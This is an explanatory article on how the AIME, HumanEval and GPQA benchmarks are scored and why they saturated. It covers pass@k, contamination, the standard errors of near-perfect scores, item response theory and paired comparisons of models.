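# Benchmark saturation and memorisation in closed-ended tests of language models: AIME, HumanEval and GPQA

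## How AIME, HumanEval and GPQA are built and scored

A benchmark is a standard test for comparing language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants. Developers publish benchmark scores when they release a model, and companies and governments use those scores to judge what the model can do. Many of the best-known benchmarks are closed-ended, meaning that they have a fixed set of questions and a program checks the answers against a key. When the answer is code, the program instead runs unit tests, which feed the code chosen inputs and compare its output with the expected result. Each question or task is called an item.

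The best models now score near the maximum on many of these tests. When the leading models all score about the same, a test no longer shows which is better. A right answer may also come from memory, because models learn from text gathered across the internet, where test questions circulate. Three widely used benchmarks illustrate both problems: AIME (competition mathematics), HumanEval (short programs) and GPQA (graduate-level science).

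### Why developers use closed-ended tests

In *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026), the research institute Epoch AI describes the usual benchmark design: text-only tasks, answers that are easy to grade, and problems that human experts can solve within several hours. Epoch AI considers this design obsolete for the strongest models but concedes that the alternatives take more time and money to create, which partly explains why the design lasted so long.

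Running such a test costs very little. The top scorer on the *GPQA Diamond* results page of Vals AI, a company that tests models, is Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. It used about 7,690 tokens (word fragments) per question at $12 per million output tokens, so one pass through the 198 questions costs less than $20. No human grades the answers. With Inspect Evals' *GPQA*, part of a public library of test code, a single command puts all the questions to a model and grades the replies.

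Anyone with access to the model can repeat the test, but the results are comparable only if the prompt, reasoning setting and grading script match. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 scored 65.2% in the run that Inspect Evals reports and 86.6% in Vals AI's run on the same 198 questions. The most likely cause is a difference in how much the model reasoned before answering. *VeRA* (2026), a project that generates new variants of test questions, lists 86.4% for GPT-5.1 at its high reasoning setting and 69.9% for the chat version, which is consistent with this explanation.

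### AIME

The Mathematical Association of America (MAA) holds the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) every year for high-school students. The MAA says it invites at least the top 2.5% of scorers on one qualifying contest, the AMC 10, and at least the top 5% on another, the AMC 12. Students have three hours to answer 15 questions, and every answer is an integer from 0 to 999. There are two versions each year, AIME I and AIME II, and students may take the second only if they cannot take the first. Testers of language models usually combine the two, which gives 30 questions a year, each worth 3.3 percentage points.

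An older contest manual from MAA (2008) defines the score as the number of correct answers, with no partial credit and no penalty for a wrong one. This rule suits machine grading. The script in Inspect Evals' *AIME 2026* (2026) strips the typesetting marks from the final answer, compares the number with the answer key and records the item as right or wrong. It does not check the working, so a faulty argument that ends in the right integer earns full marks.

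OpenAI chose AIME for the launch of its reasoning model o1 because frontier models (the most capable available at a given date) did so well on two older mathematics benchmarks, MATH and GSM8K, that these no longer distinguished between them. OpenAI's announcement, *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), also shows how much a score depends on the number of attempts. On the 2024 AIME papers, o1 averaged 74% with one sampled answer per problem, but reached 83% when OpenAI took the most common answer among 64 samples and 93% when a learned scoring function ranked 1,000 samples. Only the 74% is comparable with a student's single attempt.

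### HumanEval and pass@k

*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced HumanEval together with Codex, an OpenAI model further trained on public code. The benchmark has 164 Python problems, each with a function's name and inputs and a short description of what the function should do. The model writes the rest of the function, and a grading program runs it against unit tests, an average of 7.7 per problem, in a sealed environment in case the code is harmful.

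Chen and colleagues compare some of the HumanEval problems to simple software interview questions, but difficulty varies considerably. A single attempt by Codex passed with probability 0.9 when the task was to write a function that adds 1 to every number in a list. The probability was 0.17 for a function that sums the odd numbers in even positions of a list, and 0.005 for one that undoes a given scrambling of a string.

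Unit tests replaced an older method that measured how closely a program's text resembled a reference solution. Many different programs can do the same job, and Chen and colleagues found that wrong programs often resembled the reference more closely than correct ones did. They wrote HumanEval's problems by hand so that Codex would not have seen them in training. Codex was trained on a large part of GitHub, the main public store of code, which already held solutions to problems from many sources, including more than ten collections of answers to problems from one programming contest site.

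The simplest score on any of these tests is accuracy, the share of items that the model answers correctly. With one sampled answer per item, programmers call the same quantity pass@1. More generally, pass@k is the chance that at least one of k sampled answers to an item is correct. A tester could draw k samples and see whether any passes, but the result would vary a lot from run to run. Chen and colleagues instead draw a larger number n of samples (200 in their experiments), count the number c that pass, and compute for each item

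$$1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The benchmark's pass@k is the average of this quantity over all items. The fraction's denominator counts the ways to choose k samples out of n, and its numerator counts the choices that contain only failures, so the fraction is the share of choices with no correct answer.

Suppose a model writes five programs for one item and two of them pass, so n = 5 and c = 2. There are ten ways to pick two of the five programs, and three of those pairs contain only failures, so the pass@2 estimate for the item is 1 − 3/10 = 0.7. If none of the five programs for a second item passes, its estimate is 0, and pass@2 over the two items is the average, 0.35.

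Chen and colleagues show that calculating pass@2 directly from the observed pass rate, which here is 2/5 and would give 1 − (1 − 0.4)² = 0.64, is biased. Suppose a model solves an item half the time, so that the true pass@2 is 0.75, and we draw only two samples. The direct calculation gives 0, 0.75 or 1, depending on whether none, one or both pass, and these values average 0.625 when weighted by their probabilities. The formula above gives 0, 1 and 1 in the same cases, which average 0.75. It is unbiased because every choice of k samples is a set of k independent tries. If p is the true chance of success on one try, all k fail with probability (1 − p)^k, and averaging over many such choices does not change the expected value.

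The number of tries matters as much on HumanEval as on AIME. Codex solved 28.8% of HumanEval with one sample per problem and 70.2% with 100. The second figure assumes that someone uses the unit tests to pick out a working program, which users can seldom do. Chen and colleagues report that a version of Codex with extra training on standalone functions solved 77.5% under that assumption, but only 44.5% when they kept just the sample the model gave the highest average probability.

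Testers compute pass@1 in more than one way. Some average over many random samples. Others turn off the randomness and take one deterministic answer per problem, as *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026) does, so each problem counts as either solved or unsolved.

### GPQA

GPQA stands for "Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A". David Rein and seven colleagues presented it in 2024 as a set of 448 questions in biology, physics and chemistry, each with four options. They wanted questions that specialists could answer but other clever people could not, even with a search engine. The set cost about $120,000 to build, mostly in fees to experts.

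A specialist wrote each GPQA question, and a second specialist in the same field tried to answer it and commented. The writer could then revise the question before another specialist tried it. Three skilled non-experts, people with expertise in other fields, also attempted it with free use of the web. They spent more than half an hour on each question on average and could earn large bonuses for correct answers.

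The experts agreed with the question writer 65% of the time across all the questions collected, before any filtering. A review of the answers that differed found that in about a quarter of cases the expert had described making a mistake. Counting these as agreement raises the figure to 74% (65 plus a quarter of the remaining 35). Some of the remaining disagreement reflects flawed questions. Non-experts reached 34%, a figure that *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) also reports.

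Most published GPQA scores come from GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions. A question could be included if both experts answered it correctly, or if one did and the other made a clear mistake. Vals AI notes that no more than one of the three non-experts could also have answered it correctly.

The human figures for Diamond are hard to use because the selection of questions depended on the experts' answers. LabIndex, a website that catalogues benchmarks, lists expert accuracy on Diamond as 81.3%. Every Diamond question has at least one correct expert out of two, so expert accuracy on the subset could not have been below 50%, whatever the experts knew. If the 81.3% covers both experts on each question, one expert answered wrongly on about 74 of the 198 questions, and the figure mostly reflects how many such questions were included. I would not read a model score of 85% as "better than experts"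 on that basis.

The selection raises expert accuracy but lowers non-expert accuracy. At most one of three non-experts answered each Diamond question correctly, so their accuracy on Diamond cannot exceed 33.3%. *All evaluations*, a list of tests from the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis, gives 65% for experts and 34% for non-experts in its entry for Diamond, but those figures are for the wider set.

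A fairer comparison needs experts whose answers played no part in selecting the questions. OpenAI recruited people with PhDs to answer the Diamond questions in 2024 and reported that o1 surpassed them. Inspect Evals lists a human expert baseline of 69.7%, well below 81.3%, as expected from new experts. But it credits that number to the GPQA paper, which gives 65% and 74%, so the origin of the 69.7% remains unclear.

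### What guessing earns

The formats differ most in what a model can score by luck.

| Benchmark | Items | Form of answer | Check | Score from blind guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME | 30 a year | Integer from 0 to 999 | Match with key | 0.1% |
| HumanEval | 164 | Python function | Unit tests | Practically 0% |
| GPQA | 448 (Diamond: 198) | One of four options | Match with key | 25% |

Blind guessing would give, on average, 0.03 correct answers out of 30 on AIME and between 49 and 50 out of 198 on GPQA Diamond. HumanEval has no list of options to guess from, and GPT-3, the general-purpose model from which OpenAI developed Codex, solved none of its problems.

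Low GPQA scores overstate what test-takers know, because guessing blindly among the four options gives 25% on average. If people either know an answer or guess blindly, the non-experts' score of 34% means they knew about 12% of the answers, since 12% plus a quarter of the remaining 88% makes 34%. This correction is rough, because real test-takers can often rule out an option or two, but it shows how little the non-experts gained from half an hour on the web.

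### Saturation, stagnation, contamination and memorisation

Saturation, stagnation, contamination and memorisation are different things, though people often use the words as if they described one problem. Saturation and stagnation concern how the best models at the time perform on a test. Contamination concerns what was in a model's training data, and memorisation concerns how a model arrives at a particular answer.

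Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, call a benchmark saturated when the top models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and near the benchmark's ceiling. The ceiling is the highest score achievable in practice, which may be below 100% if the answer key contains errors. The definition does not include human performance, because models can pass the human level and still differ measurably from one another.

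A test can saturate even if none of its questions have leaked into training data. Every frontier model will get practically all of a hundred new sums of two seven-digit numbers right by working them out. No training set could hold more than a small fraction of the possible sums. GPQA Diamond is a less clear case of high scores with no sign of memorisation. In *VeRA*, 16 models averaged 79.3% on the original questions and 79.4% on 871 new variants. But *VeRA* does not treat this comparison as a test of familiarity, partly because language models validated the answers to the variants.

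Akhtar and colleagues call a benchmark stagnant if the top models are indistinguishable but score well below the ceiling. They acknowledge that stagnation and saturation are often hard to tell apart, since nobody knows exactly where the ceiling lies. HumanEval was stagnant for one family of models when it was released. Chen and colleagues found that all the GPT models without special training on code scored near 0%, so the test could not rank them. The problems were newly written, so the models could not have memorised them. After training on code, a small Codex model scored 13.2% and a larger one 28.8%. A new method can therefore end stagnation, whereas a saturated test has little room left to measure improvement.

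Contamination is the presence of test items, their answers or close variants in a model's training data. It may not raise the model's score. In *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) trained small models from scratch and deliberately added benchmark questions to the training text. Some questions appeared 12 times each during one model's long training run. Afterwards the model did no better on them than on questions it had never seen, and models of that size scored far below the maximum on both. The effect of heavier exposure may last longer. In a later experiment, *Train Once, Answer All* (2025), a model that had seen questions 144 times still had a measurable advantage on them after a long period of further training.

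Memorisation means answering an item from a stored copy or association instead of working it out, and it can happen without contamination. A model that correctly answers a newly written question about a common textbook fact is drawing on memory, even if neither the question nor its answer key was in the training data. This is the ability that tests of factual recall, such as Artificial Analysis's AA-Omniscience, are meant to measure. AIME is meant to measure problem-solving, which an answer from memory does not demonstrate.

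## How scores reached the ceiling

In the summer of 2024, the best models solved about 90% of HumanEval problems, between 50% and 60% of GPQA Diamond, and fewer than 20% of AIME problems. Less than two years later, the best models scored above 95% on GPQA Diamond and AIME, and the top HumanEval score had reached 99% by then.

### The best scores from 2021 to 2026

Combining scores from different evaluators would make progress on GPQA harder to trace. Anthropic reported 65% on GPQA Diamond for the October 2024 version of its model Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but Epoch AI ran the same model 16 times and got 55% on average, give or take 3 points. Epoch AI also recorded about 15% for some older models, worse than blind guessing, because the models did not write their answers in the format its strict grading script required. Some of the early progress on GPQA may therefore reflect models learning to follow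 instructions.

Vals AI tested models from GPT-3.5 onwards on GPQA Diamond, so its results form a fairly consistent series. Its AIME results combine the 2024 and 2025 papers (60 questions), with eight runs per model. The table shows some of the leading models in both series. The AIME figure for GPT-4o is for the August 2024 version.

| Model | Released | GPQA Diamond | AIME 2024 and 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
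| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30.6% | no result |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 50.3% | 14.0% |
| o1 | December 2024 | 73.2% | 71.5% |
| o3 | April 2025 | 84.1% | 85.3% |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 88.1% | 90.6% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 85.6% | 93.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 91.7% | 96.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | February 2026 | 95.5% | 98.1% |

GPT-3.5 did little better than guessing on GPQA Diamond. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview missed only nine of the 198 questions, and on AIME it gave nine wrong answers in 480. Vals AI kept adding models to its GPQA list until September 2026, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5.1, but none beat Gemini's score from February. The highest independent result by October 2026 was only slightly better, at 96.3%. Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* lists that score for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on its "xhigh" reasoning setting and 96.1% on "max", so the most expensive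 setting no longer produced more correct answers.

On AIME, models overtook nearly all the human entrants within about a year. Vals AI puts the median human score at 4 to 6 of the 15 questions (27% to 40%), while GPT-4o averaged about two. *MathArena* (Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) tested models on recent mathematics competitions, with four answers per question. GPT-5 scored 95.0% on the 2025 AIME, compared with 84.4% for the top 1% of human entrants. GPT-5 came out six months after that contest, so it may have recalled some answers instead of working them out.

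Later models scored higher still, with GPT-5.2 reaching 99.0% on Artificial Analysis' *AIME 2025 Benchmark*, an average of 0.3 wrong answers in 30. Scores were only slightly lower on new questions. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a follow-up from the MathArena project, reports 97% for GPT-5.5 on the 2026 AIME papers.

HumanEval has the longest history of the three tests. In July 2021, Chen and colleagues reported that the best version of Codex solved 37.7% of the problems with one attempt each. GPT-J, the best model in their summary without special training on code, solved 11.4%. OpenAI's *simple-evals*, a public table of the company's test results, lists later scores of 83.7% for a November 2023 preview of GPT-4 Turbo, 91.0% for the first version of GPT-4o and 92.4% for the reasoning model o1-preview. In April 2025, o4-mini reached 99.3% at its high reasoning setting, missing about one of the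 164 problems.

That was the last record in OpenAI's table, which the company stopped updating for new models in July 2025. It called two other tests saturated, MGSM (school mathematics in several languages) and DROP (reading comprehension), but gave no reason specific to HumanEval. The table also includes HumanEval scores that other developers reported, such as 92.0% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 89.0% for the largest Llama 3.1 and 88.4% for Grok 2. All of those models date from 2024 or earlier.

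In one of the last entries, OpenAI's o3 at its high setting scored an oddly low 88.4% on HumanEval, missing about 19 problems, although it beat o4-mini on GPQA. OpenAI does not explain the result. The format of o3's replies may have contributed, since a grading script has to find the code in a reply before it can run it.

### Code training and larger models

Scores on the three tests rose for different reasons. GPT-4o solved nine in ten HumanEval problems but only half of GPQA Diamond and a seventh of AIME. It did not produce the long hidden reasoning that later models do, so such reasoning cannot explain most of the rise in HumanEval scores.

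Experiments by Chen and colleagues suggest that model size and training on code both raised HumanEval scores. Within the Codex family, the pass rate rose smoothly with the number of parameters, the values a model learns in training. The training data mattered even more. A Codex model with 300 million parameters did about as well as GPT-J, which had 6 billion parameters but was trained on a broad mix of text that was only 8% code. Extra training on standalone functions, the kind of program HumanEval tests, raised the largest Codex model's score from 28.8% to 37.7%. Later models were larger and trained on more code, which probably explains much of the rise to 90%.

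### Written-out reasoning

Scores on AIME and the harder part of GPQA reached the ceiling when models began to write out long reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answered. A language model produces text one token at a time and does a limited amount of computation for each, so writing out intermediate results gives it more computation before it has to answer. It can also build on those results, notice a mistake and try another approach.

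Several developers let users turn extended reasoning on or off, so the same model can be tested with and without it. The figures below come from Vals AI, with the average tokens per question in brackets.

| Model | GPQA, off | GPQA, on | AIME, off | AIME, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 67.4% (1,760) | 75.3% (13,570) | 22.3% (1,660) | 44.6% (26,500) |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 76.3% (2,490) | 80.3% (9,400) | 64.8% (3,420) | 84.6% (11,420) |
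| Claude Opus 4.5 | 79.6% (1,960) | 85.9% (10,490) | 76.9% (1,310) | 95.4% (17,740) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (September 2025) | 81.6% (6,370) | 76.5% (6,290) | 49.8% (17,530) | 51.5% (16,900) |

For the first three models, longer reasoning added 4 to 8 points on GPQA and 19 to 22 on AIME. These gains understate the value of written reasoning, because Vals AI prompts every model to reason step by step, so even the runs with thinking off contain some. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote about as much with thinking off as with it on, and turning it on barely raised its AIME score and lowered its GPQA score by 5 points. This suggests that the amount of reasoning a model writes matters more than whether thinking is turned on.

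Longer reasoning cannot fully explain the rise in scores. Claude Opus 4.5 with thinking off scored 76.9% on AIME, far above the 44.6% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking on, and used about a twentieth as many tokens. The model itself had changed between February and November 2025, perhaps through better training or exposure to the AIME problems, which were public by then.

### Reinforcement learning on checkable answers

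Reinforcement learning trains a model by reward. For a mathematics problem with a known answer, the model writes many solutions and a program checks the final number in each. Training then makes the kind of working that led to correct answers more likely. Nobody has to write a worked solution or judge the individual steps.

OpenAI introduced o1 in September 2024 and said it had trained the model with large-scale reinforcement learning on the chain of thought. Its announcement does not say which problems it used or how it rewarded the model's answers. OpenAI's plot shows o1's accuracy on AIME rising steadily as the computation spent on this training multiplied. With one answer per question, o1 scored 74% on the 2024 AIME, while GPT-4o scored 9.3% according to OpenAI's results table and 12% according to the announcement's text. On GPQA Diamond, GPT-4o scored 50.6% and o1 scored 77.3%.

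The GPQA gains differed sharply by subject. From GPT-4o to o1, physics scores rose from 59.5% to 92.8% and chemistry scores from 40.2% to 64.7%, but biology scores rose only from 61.6% to 69.2%. Physics questions often mainly require choosing the right equations and calculating correctly, which a model can practise. Biology questions probably depend more on whether the model has the relevant facts.

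GPT-4o and o1 may differ in other ways that OpenAI has not described. Two models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, allow a closer comparison because the reasoning model R1 was built on the same base model as DeepSeek V3. On AIME, Vals AI measured 27.5% for V3 and 74.0% for R1. R1 also wrote nearly three times as much per question, so the 46.5-point difference combines the effects of its training and its longer answers. These effects are hard to separate because the training makes the longer answers useful.

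### More computation per question

Developers can raise a reasoning model's score after training by letting the model work longer. OpenAI's *simple-evals* table lists scores for the same models at low, medium and high reasoning settings. On GPQA, o4-mini went from 73.6% to 77.6% to 81.3%, and the older o3-mini from 67.6% to 74.9% to 77.2%. On HumanEval, o4-mini rose from 95.9% to 99.3%. This is the cleanest evidence of the three, because only the amount the model writes changes.

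A tester can also run a model many times on each question and take the most common answer. This worked well for o1 on AIME, where OpenAI reported 83% with 64 samples, but on GPQA Diamond it raised o1's score only from 77.3% to 78.0%. Voting helps when wrong answers vary and the right one recurs. An AIME answer can be any of 1,000 integers, so wrong attempts rarely give the same answer. GPQA questions have only four options, and a model that lacks a necessary fact is likely to choose the same wrong one repeatedly.

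### Why these methods suit closed-ended questions

Closed-ended questions can be graded automatically, as reinforcement learning requires, so a model can practise on huge numbers of them. The questions also contain everything needed to answer them except background knowledge. This matters because spending more time on a calculation can help only if the calculation is what the model is missing.

OpenAI's results in a programming contest show how much extra computation can raise scores when grading is automatic. A version of o1 with extra training on programming entered the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a contest for school students, under the same limit of 50 submissions per problem as the human contestants. It scored 213 points by choosing carefully which programs to submit, while choosing at random would have earned about 156. With 10,000 submissions per problem, it scored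 362 without careful selection, which was above the gold-medal threshold.

Early results outside closed-ended tests were weaker. On open-ended requests, human raters preferred o1-preview to GPT-4o by a wide margin for tasks heavy in reasoning, but not for some writing tasks. In 2025 tests by Balunovic and colleagues, models that scored above 90% on AIME scored below 40% on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, where human experts graded the full proofs.

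Models also improved at writing proofs, so the new methods did not teach them only to produce final answers. The best model available before the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, another proof contest, scored just under 5% on it. GPT-5.5 scored 98% on the 2026 contest, according to *Beyond Benchmarks*. Models' performance on proofs trailed their performance on closed-ended mathematics for only about a year.

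### How evaluators retired the tests

HumanEval was the first of the three to disappear from major comparisons. Artificial Analysis combines several tests into an overall ranking, the Intelligence Index. Its *State of AI Q1 2025 Highlights Report* (2025) lists seven tests in the index, including GPQA and AIME but not HumanEval.

Artificial Analysis dropped AIME from its Intelligence Index in January 2026. VentureBeat's *Artificial Analysis overhauls its AI Intelligence Index* reports that version 4 also dropped MMLU-Pro and LiveCodeBench, because the leading models had become too good to be distinguished by such tests. With harder tests in their place, the top score on the index fell from 73 to 50 or lower. Vals AI last updated its AIME results in April 2026 and has since archived the test as saturated.

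The MathArena project started with recent competitions to avoid leaked questions, but its paper *Beyond Benchmarks* also concludes that two of them, AIME and HMMT (a similar contest run by Harvard and MIT students), are no longer useful for distinguishing frontier models. It still recommends them for evaluating smaller models and for measuring whether a new training method works. Of the competitions in the 2025 paper, the project actively maintains only Project Euler, a growing collection of problems that require programming.

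GPQA took the longest of the three to saturate. Epoch AI chose GPQA Diamond partly because models had not yet saturated it. It later added a set of AIME problems when an older mathematics test was nearing its ceiling. In May 2026 Epoch AI praised GPQA's "remarkable staying power" but called it clearly saturated, and made it the main example in its argument against the classic benchmark design.

Some evaluators kept GPQA longer than others. In June it still made up 6% of the Artificial Analysis (2026) index, and the company removed it on September 4, in version 4.2. The announcement called GPQA Diamond exceptional but saturated, and said the company had delayed changes to keep the index stable while several major models came out (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Vals AI last updated its GPQA results that same week and archived the test, also because of saturation.

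By late October none of the three tests counted towards the index. Artificial Analysis' methods description, *Intelligence Benchmarking*, now lists GPQA Diamond and AIME 2025 as "legacy evaluations". Saturation was only part of the reason for the redesign. Artificial Analysis (2026) based 60% of version 5 on tests with private questions or withheld answers. It had already increased that share in September to make it harder for developers to game the results.

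## Why near-perfect scores cannot rank models

Evaluators retired AIME and GPQA because the leading models' scores had become too close to tell apart. On tests of this size, the standard error, which measures how much a score can change by chance, is often larger than the gap between two leading models.

### The standard error of a score

Suppose a model has a probability s of answering each question correctly, and count a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. The average is then s. A right answer lies 1 − s above the average and a wrong one lies s below it, so the variance (the average squared distance from the average) is s(1 − s)² + (1 − s)s², which simplifies to s(1 − s). Variances of independent answers add up, so the number of right answers out of n has a variance of n times s(1 − s). Dividing that number by n to get an accuracy divides the variance by n², which leaves s(1 − s)/n.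 The standard error is the square root:

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{s(1-s)}{n}}$$

Nobody knows the true s, so testers use the observed score instead. In 2026, GPT-5.5 scored 97% on the 30 problems of one year's AIME, which gives a standard error of 3.1 points. One problem is worth 3.3 points, so solving one more or one fewer moves the score by about one standard error.

By convention, a difference counts as more than chance if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors, which would happen about one time in twenty with two equally good models. If testers treat the two scores as independent measurements, the squared standard errors add, so the difference between two models near 97% has a standard error of 4.4 points. The higher-scoring model would need to lead by 8.6 points, but a model at 97% is only 3 points below the maximum.

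Scores on longer tests have smaller standard errors. At a score of 97%, the standard error is 1.3 percentage points on HumanEval, which has 164 problems, and 1.2 points on GPQA Diamond, which has 198 questions.

As scores approach 100%, the gaps between models shrink faster than the standard errors do. High scores still look precise because their standard errors are smaller than those of middling scores, such as the 9.1 points for a score of 50% on AIME. Suppose a new model makes half as many mistakes on GPQA Diamond as an old one. If the error rate falls from 40% to 20%, the gap is 20 points, or about 4.5 standard errors of the difference. If it falls from 4% to 2%, the gap is 2 points, or about 1.2 standard errors. The test would need about 560 questions for that 2-point gap to reach 1.96 standard errors.

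The standard error formula is unreliable near 100%. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, point out that it gives a standard error of zero for a perfect score, which would imply that a model with 30 right answers out of 30 never makes mistakes. For 29 right answers out of 30, the usual 95% interval (1.96 standard errors either side of the score) runs from 90% to 103%. In their simulations of tests with 100 questions, intervals that should have contained the true accuracy 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time.

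Bowyer and colleagues recommend Bayesian intervals or the older Wilson interval, which stays between 0% and 100%. The Wilson interval for a score of 29 out of 30 runs from 83% to 99%, and for 30 out of 30 it runs from 89% to 100%. A model that fails one in ten problems of this kind could therefore still get a perfect AIME score.

### Repeated runs and the choice of questions

A score varies for two reasons. A model may answer the same question differently on different tries, and another set of questions might have suited it better or worse. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions as a random draw from a much larger pool and splits the variance of a score accordingly:

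$$\text{Var}(\text{score}) = \frac{\text{Var}(x) + \text{E}[\sigma^2]}{n}$$

Here x is the model's chance of success on a question, which differs from question to question, and σ² is the variance of its answers to one question. Running the model K times on every question divides the σ² term by K but leaves Var(x) unchanged. In Miller's example, the chances of success are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so Var(x) is 1/12 and the average σ² is 1/6. Two runs per question cut the total variance by a third, four cut it by half, and no number can cut it by more than two thirds.

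Repeated runs are still useful. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, estimated the variation for many pairs of models and found that it was usually larger between tries than from the choice of questions. On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the standard error from the choice of questions was typically less than half of that from variation between tries.

Lowering a model's temperature, which controls how randomly it picks its words, is not a substitute for repeated runs. Wang compared a low and a high temperature on CRUXEval, a coding test. Most of the variation came from the choice of questions at the low temperature and from differences between tries at the high one, but the total was about the same. Even if a model always gives the same answer to a question, its score still depends on which questions are chosen.

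A common mistake is to count repeated answers to the same question as answers to different questions. For GPT-5's score of 95.0% on the 2025 AIME, Balunovic and colleagues report a 95% interval of plus or minus 3.9 points. That matches the formula for 120 independent answers, but GPT-5 answered 30 problems four times each. The formula for 30 answers gives a margin of 7.8 points. The right figure depends on how GPT-5's six wrong answers were spread across the problems. If it failed one problem all four times and another twice, calculating the margin from the average score on each problem gives 7.2 points.

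Miller warns against this kind of pooling and shows its effect on real tests. MGSM, the multilingual mathematics test that OpenAI called saturated, consists of 250 school problems, each given in ten languages. Treating these as 2,500 unrelated questions gave a standard error of 0.86 points, but accounting for the repeated problems raised it to 1.62.

The same caution applies to Vals AI's AIME results, where the top twelve models are within 2.7 points. Each model ran eight times on the same 60 problems. The standard error for the leader, at 98.1%, could range from 0.6 points, if every problem were equally hard for it, to 1.7 points, if it always solved some problems and always failed the rest.

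The choice of questions matters only when a test is meant to measure ability beyond those questions. Wang gives the example of a driving theory test with a published list of questions, where the goal is to know the list. Nobody needs a model that can solve only the 30 problems of the 2025 AIME, so the margin of error should account for the choice of questions.

Many published comparisons largely ignore both sources of variation. According to *evalci* (2026), which introduces a software library for comparing models, two runs of the same model can differ by more than the reported gap between two models. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Solomon Messing that the standard errors in typical evaluations are 40% to 60% too small.

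### How much a single question can tell

An item that every model solves, or that every model fails, adds the same amount to every score, so it cannot help rank the models. Between these extremes, an item's usefulness depends on how likely the models are to solve it.

Psychologists who design exams often describe this with a logistic model, part of what they call item response theory. It gives each test-taker an ability θ and each item a difficulty b, and the chance of a right answer is

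$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta-b)}}$$

An item is informative if a small change in ability, θ, changes the chance of success, p, by a lot compared with the randomness of the answer. Item information measures this exactly: it is the squared slope of p with respect to θ, divided by the variance of the answer. The slope and the variance both equal p(1 − p), so the information does too. More detailed versions of the model multiply this by a constant for each item.

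| Chance of success | Information | Items needed to match one at p = 0.5 | Chance after the same gain in ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.62 |
| 0.95 | 0.0475 | 5.3 | 0.97 |
| 0.99 | 0.0099 | 25 | 0.994 |

As the last column shows, an improvement that adds 12 points on questions of medium difficulty adds only 2 points when a model already solves 95% of the questions, and less than half a point when it solves 99%. If a model had a 0.95 chance of answering each of 198 questions correctly, those questions would give as much information about its ability as 38 questions that it had a 0.5 chance of answering correctly. If its chance were 0.99, they would give only as much information as eight such questions.

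On a multiple-choice test like GPQA, guessing lowers the information at p = 0.5 to only about 0.11, because with four options some of the right answers to a hard question are lucky. It barely affects the information at p = 0.95.

Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, build an economic model of testing on the same idea. In their model, an item separates the strongest models best when its difficulty is close to their ability, and less well if it has leaked or developers have tuned their models to it. They conclude that as models improve, the useful information is increasingly concentrated in the hardest items, which only a few experts can write. Their argument is theoretical, but GPQA Diamond illustrates it. If one model misses nine of the 198 questions and another misses twelve, at most 21 questions can affect which model ranks higher, and some of those may have wrong answer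 keys.

Researchers disagree about how far to trust item response theory for language models. *Beyond Benchmarks* uses it to estimate how models would have scored on tests they did not take. Wang cites two studies in which it did not work well and argues that models' answers vary too much between tries to show which individual questions are good. That is a reason to doubt the estimated difficulty of any one GPQA question, but questions that every model gets right cannot separate the models under any theory.

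AIME problems are so hard to guess that even one extra solution is meaningful the first time any model solves a problem that all earlier models failed. Wang makes this point about famous open problems, where a single success would be convincing. But once models solve a problem on some tries and not on others, one more success may just be luck. By 2026 the leading models solved nearly every AIME problem, so an extra solution was no longer surprising.

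### Comparing two models on the same questions

The standard error of 4.4 points for the difference between two AIME scores assumes that the scores are unrelated. But two models usually take the same test, and they tend to find the same questions hard. A paired test makes use of this by comparing the models question by question. If A and B are the two models' results on a question, then

$$\text{Var}(A-B) = \text{Var}(A) + \text{Var}(B) - 2\,\text{Cov}(A,B)$$

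When the models tend to succeed and fail on the same questions, the covariance of their scores is positive, which makes the difference between the scores less variable. An easy or hard set of questions moves both scores in the same direction, so much of its effect cancels out in the difference.

Wang uses HumanEval to show how much this helps. For two models that each solve about half of the problems, the smallest difference between their scores that would count as more than chance is as follows.

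| Method | Standard error of the difference | Smallest convincing difference |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired, one run | 6 points | 11 points |
| Unpaired, averaged over many runs | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired, one run | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired, averaged over many runs | 1 to 2 points | 2 to 4 points |

A paired test with many runs can detect differences between models that an unpaired comparison would miss. But it relies on problems where the models' results differ, and there are few of these when both models solve nearly everything.

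In an illustrative case, two models each answer GPQA Diamond once, and one gets 189 questions right and the other 186. The higher scorer alone solves five questions, and the lower scorer alone solves two. The other 191, which both models solve or both fail, do not affect the comparison. If the models were equally good, each of the seven disagreements would be like a fair coin toss. Seven tosses have 128 possible outcomes, of which 29 contain at least five heads (21 with five, 7 with six and 1 with seven) and another 29 contain at least five tails. Two equally good models would therefore produce a split at least as uneven as 5 to 2 with probability 58/128, or about 0.45.

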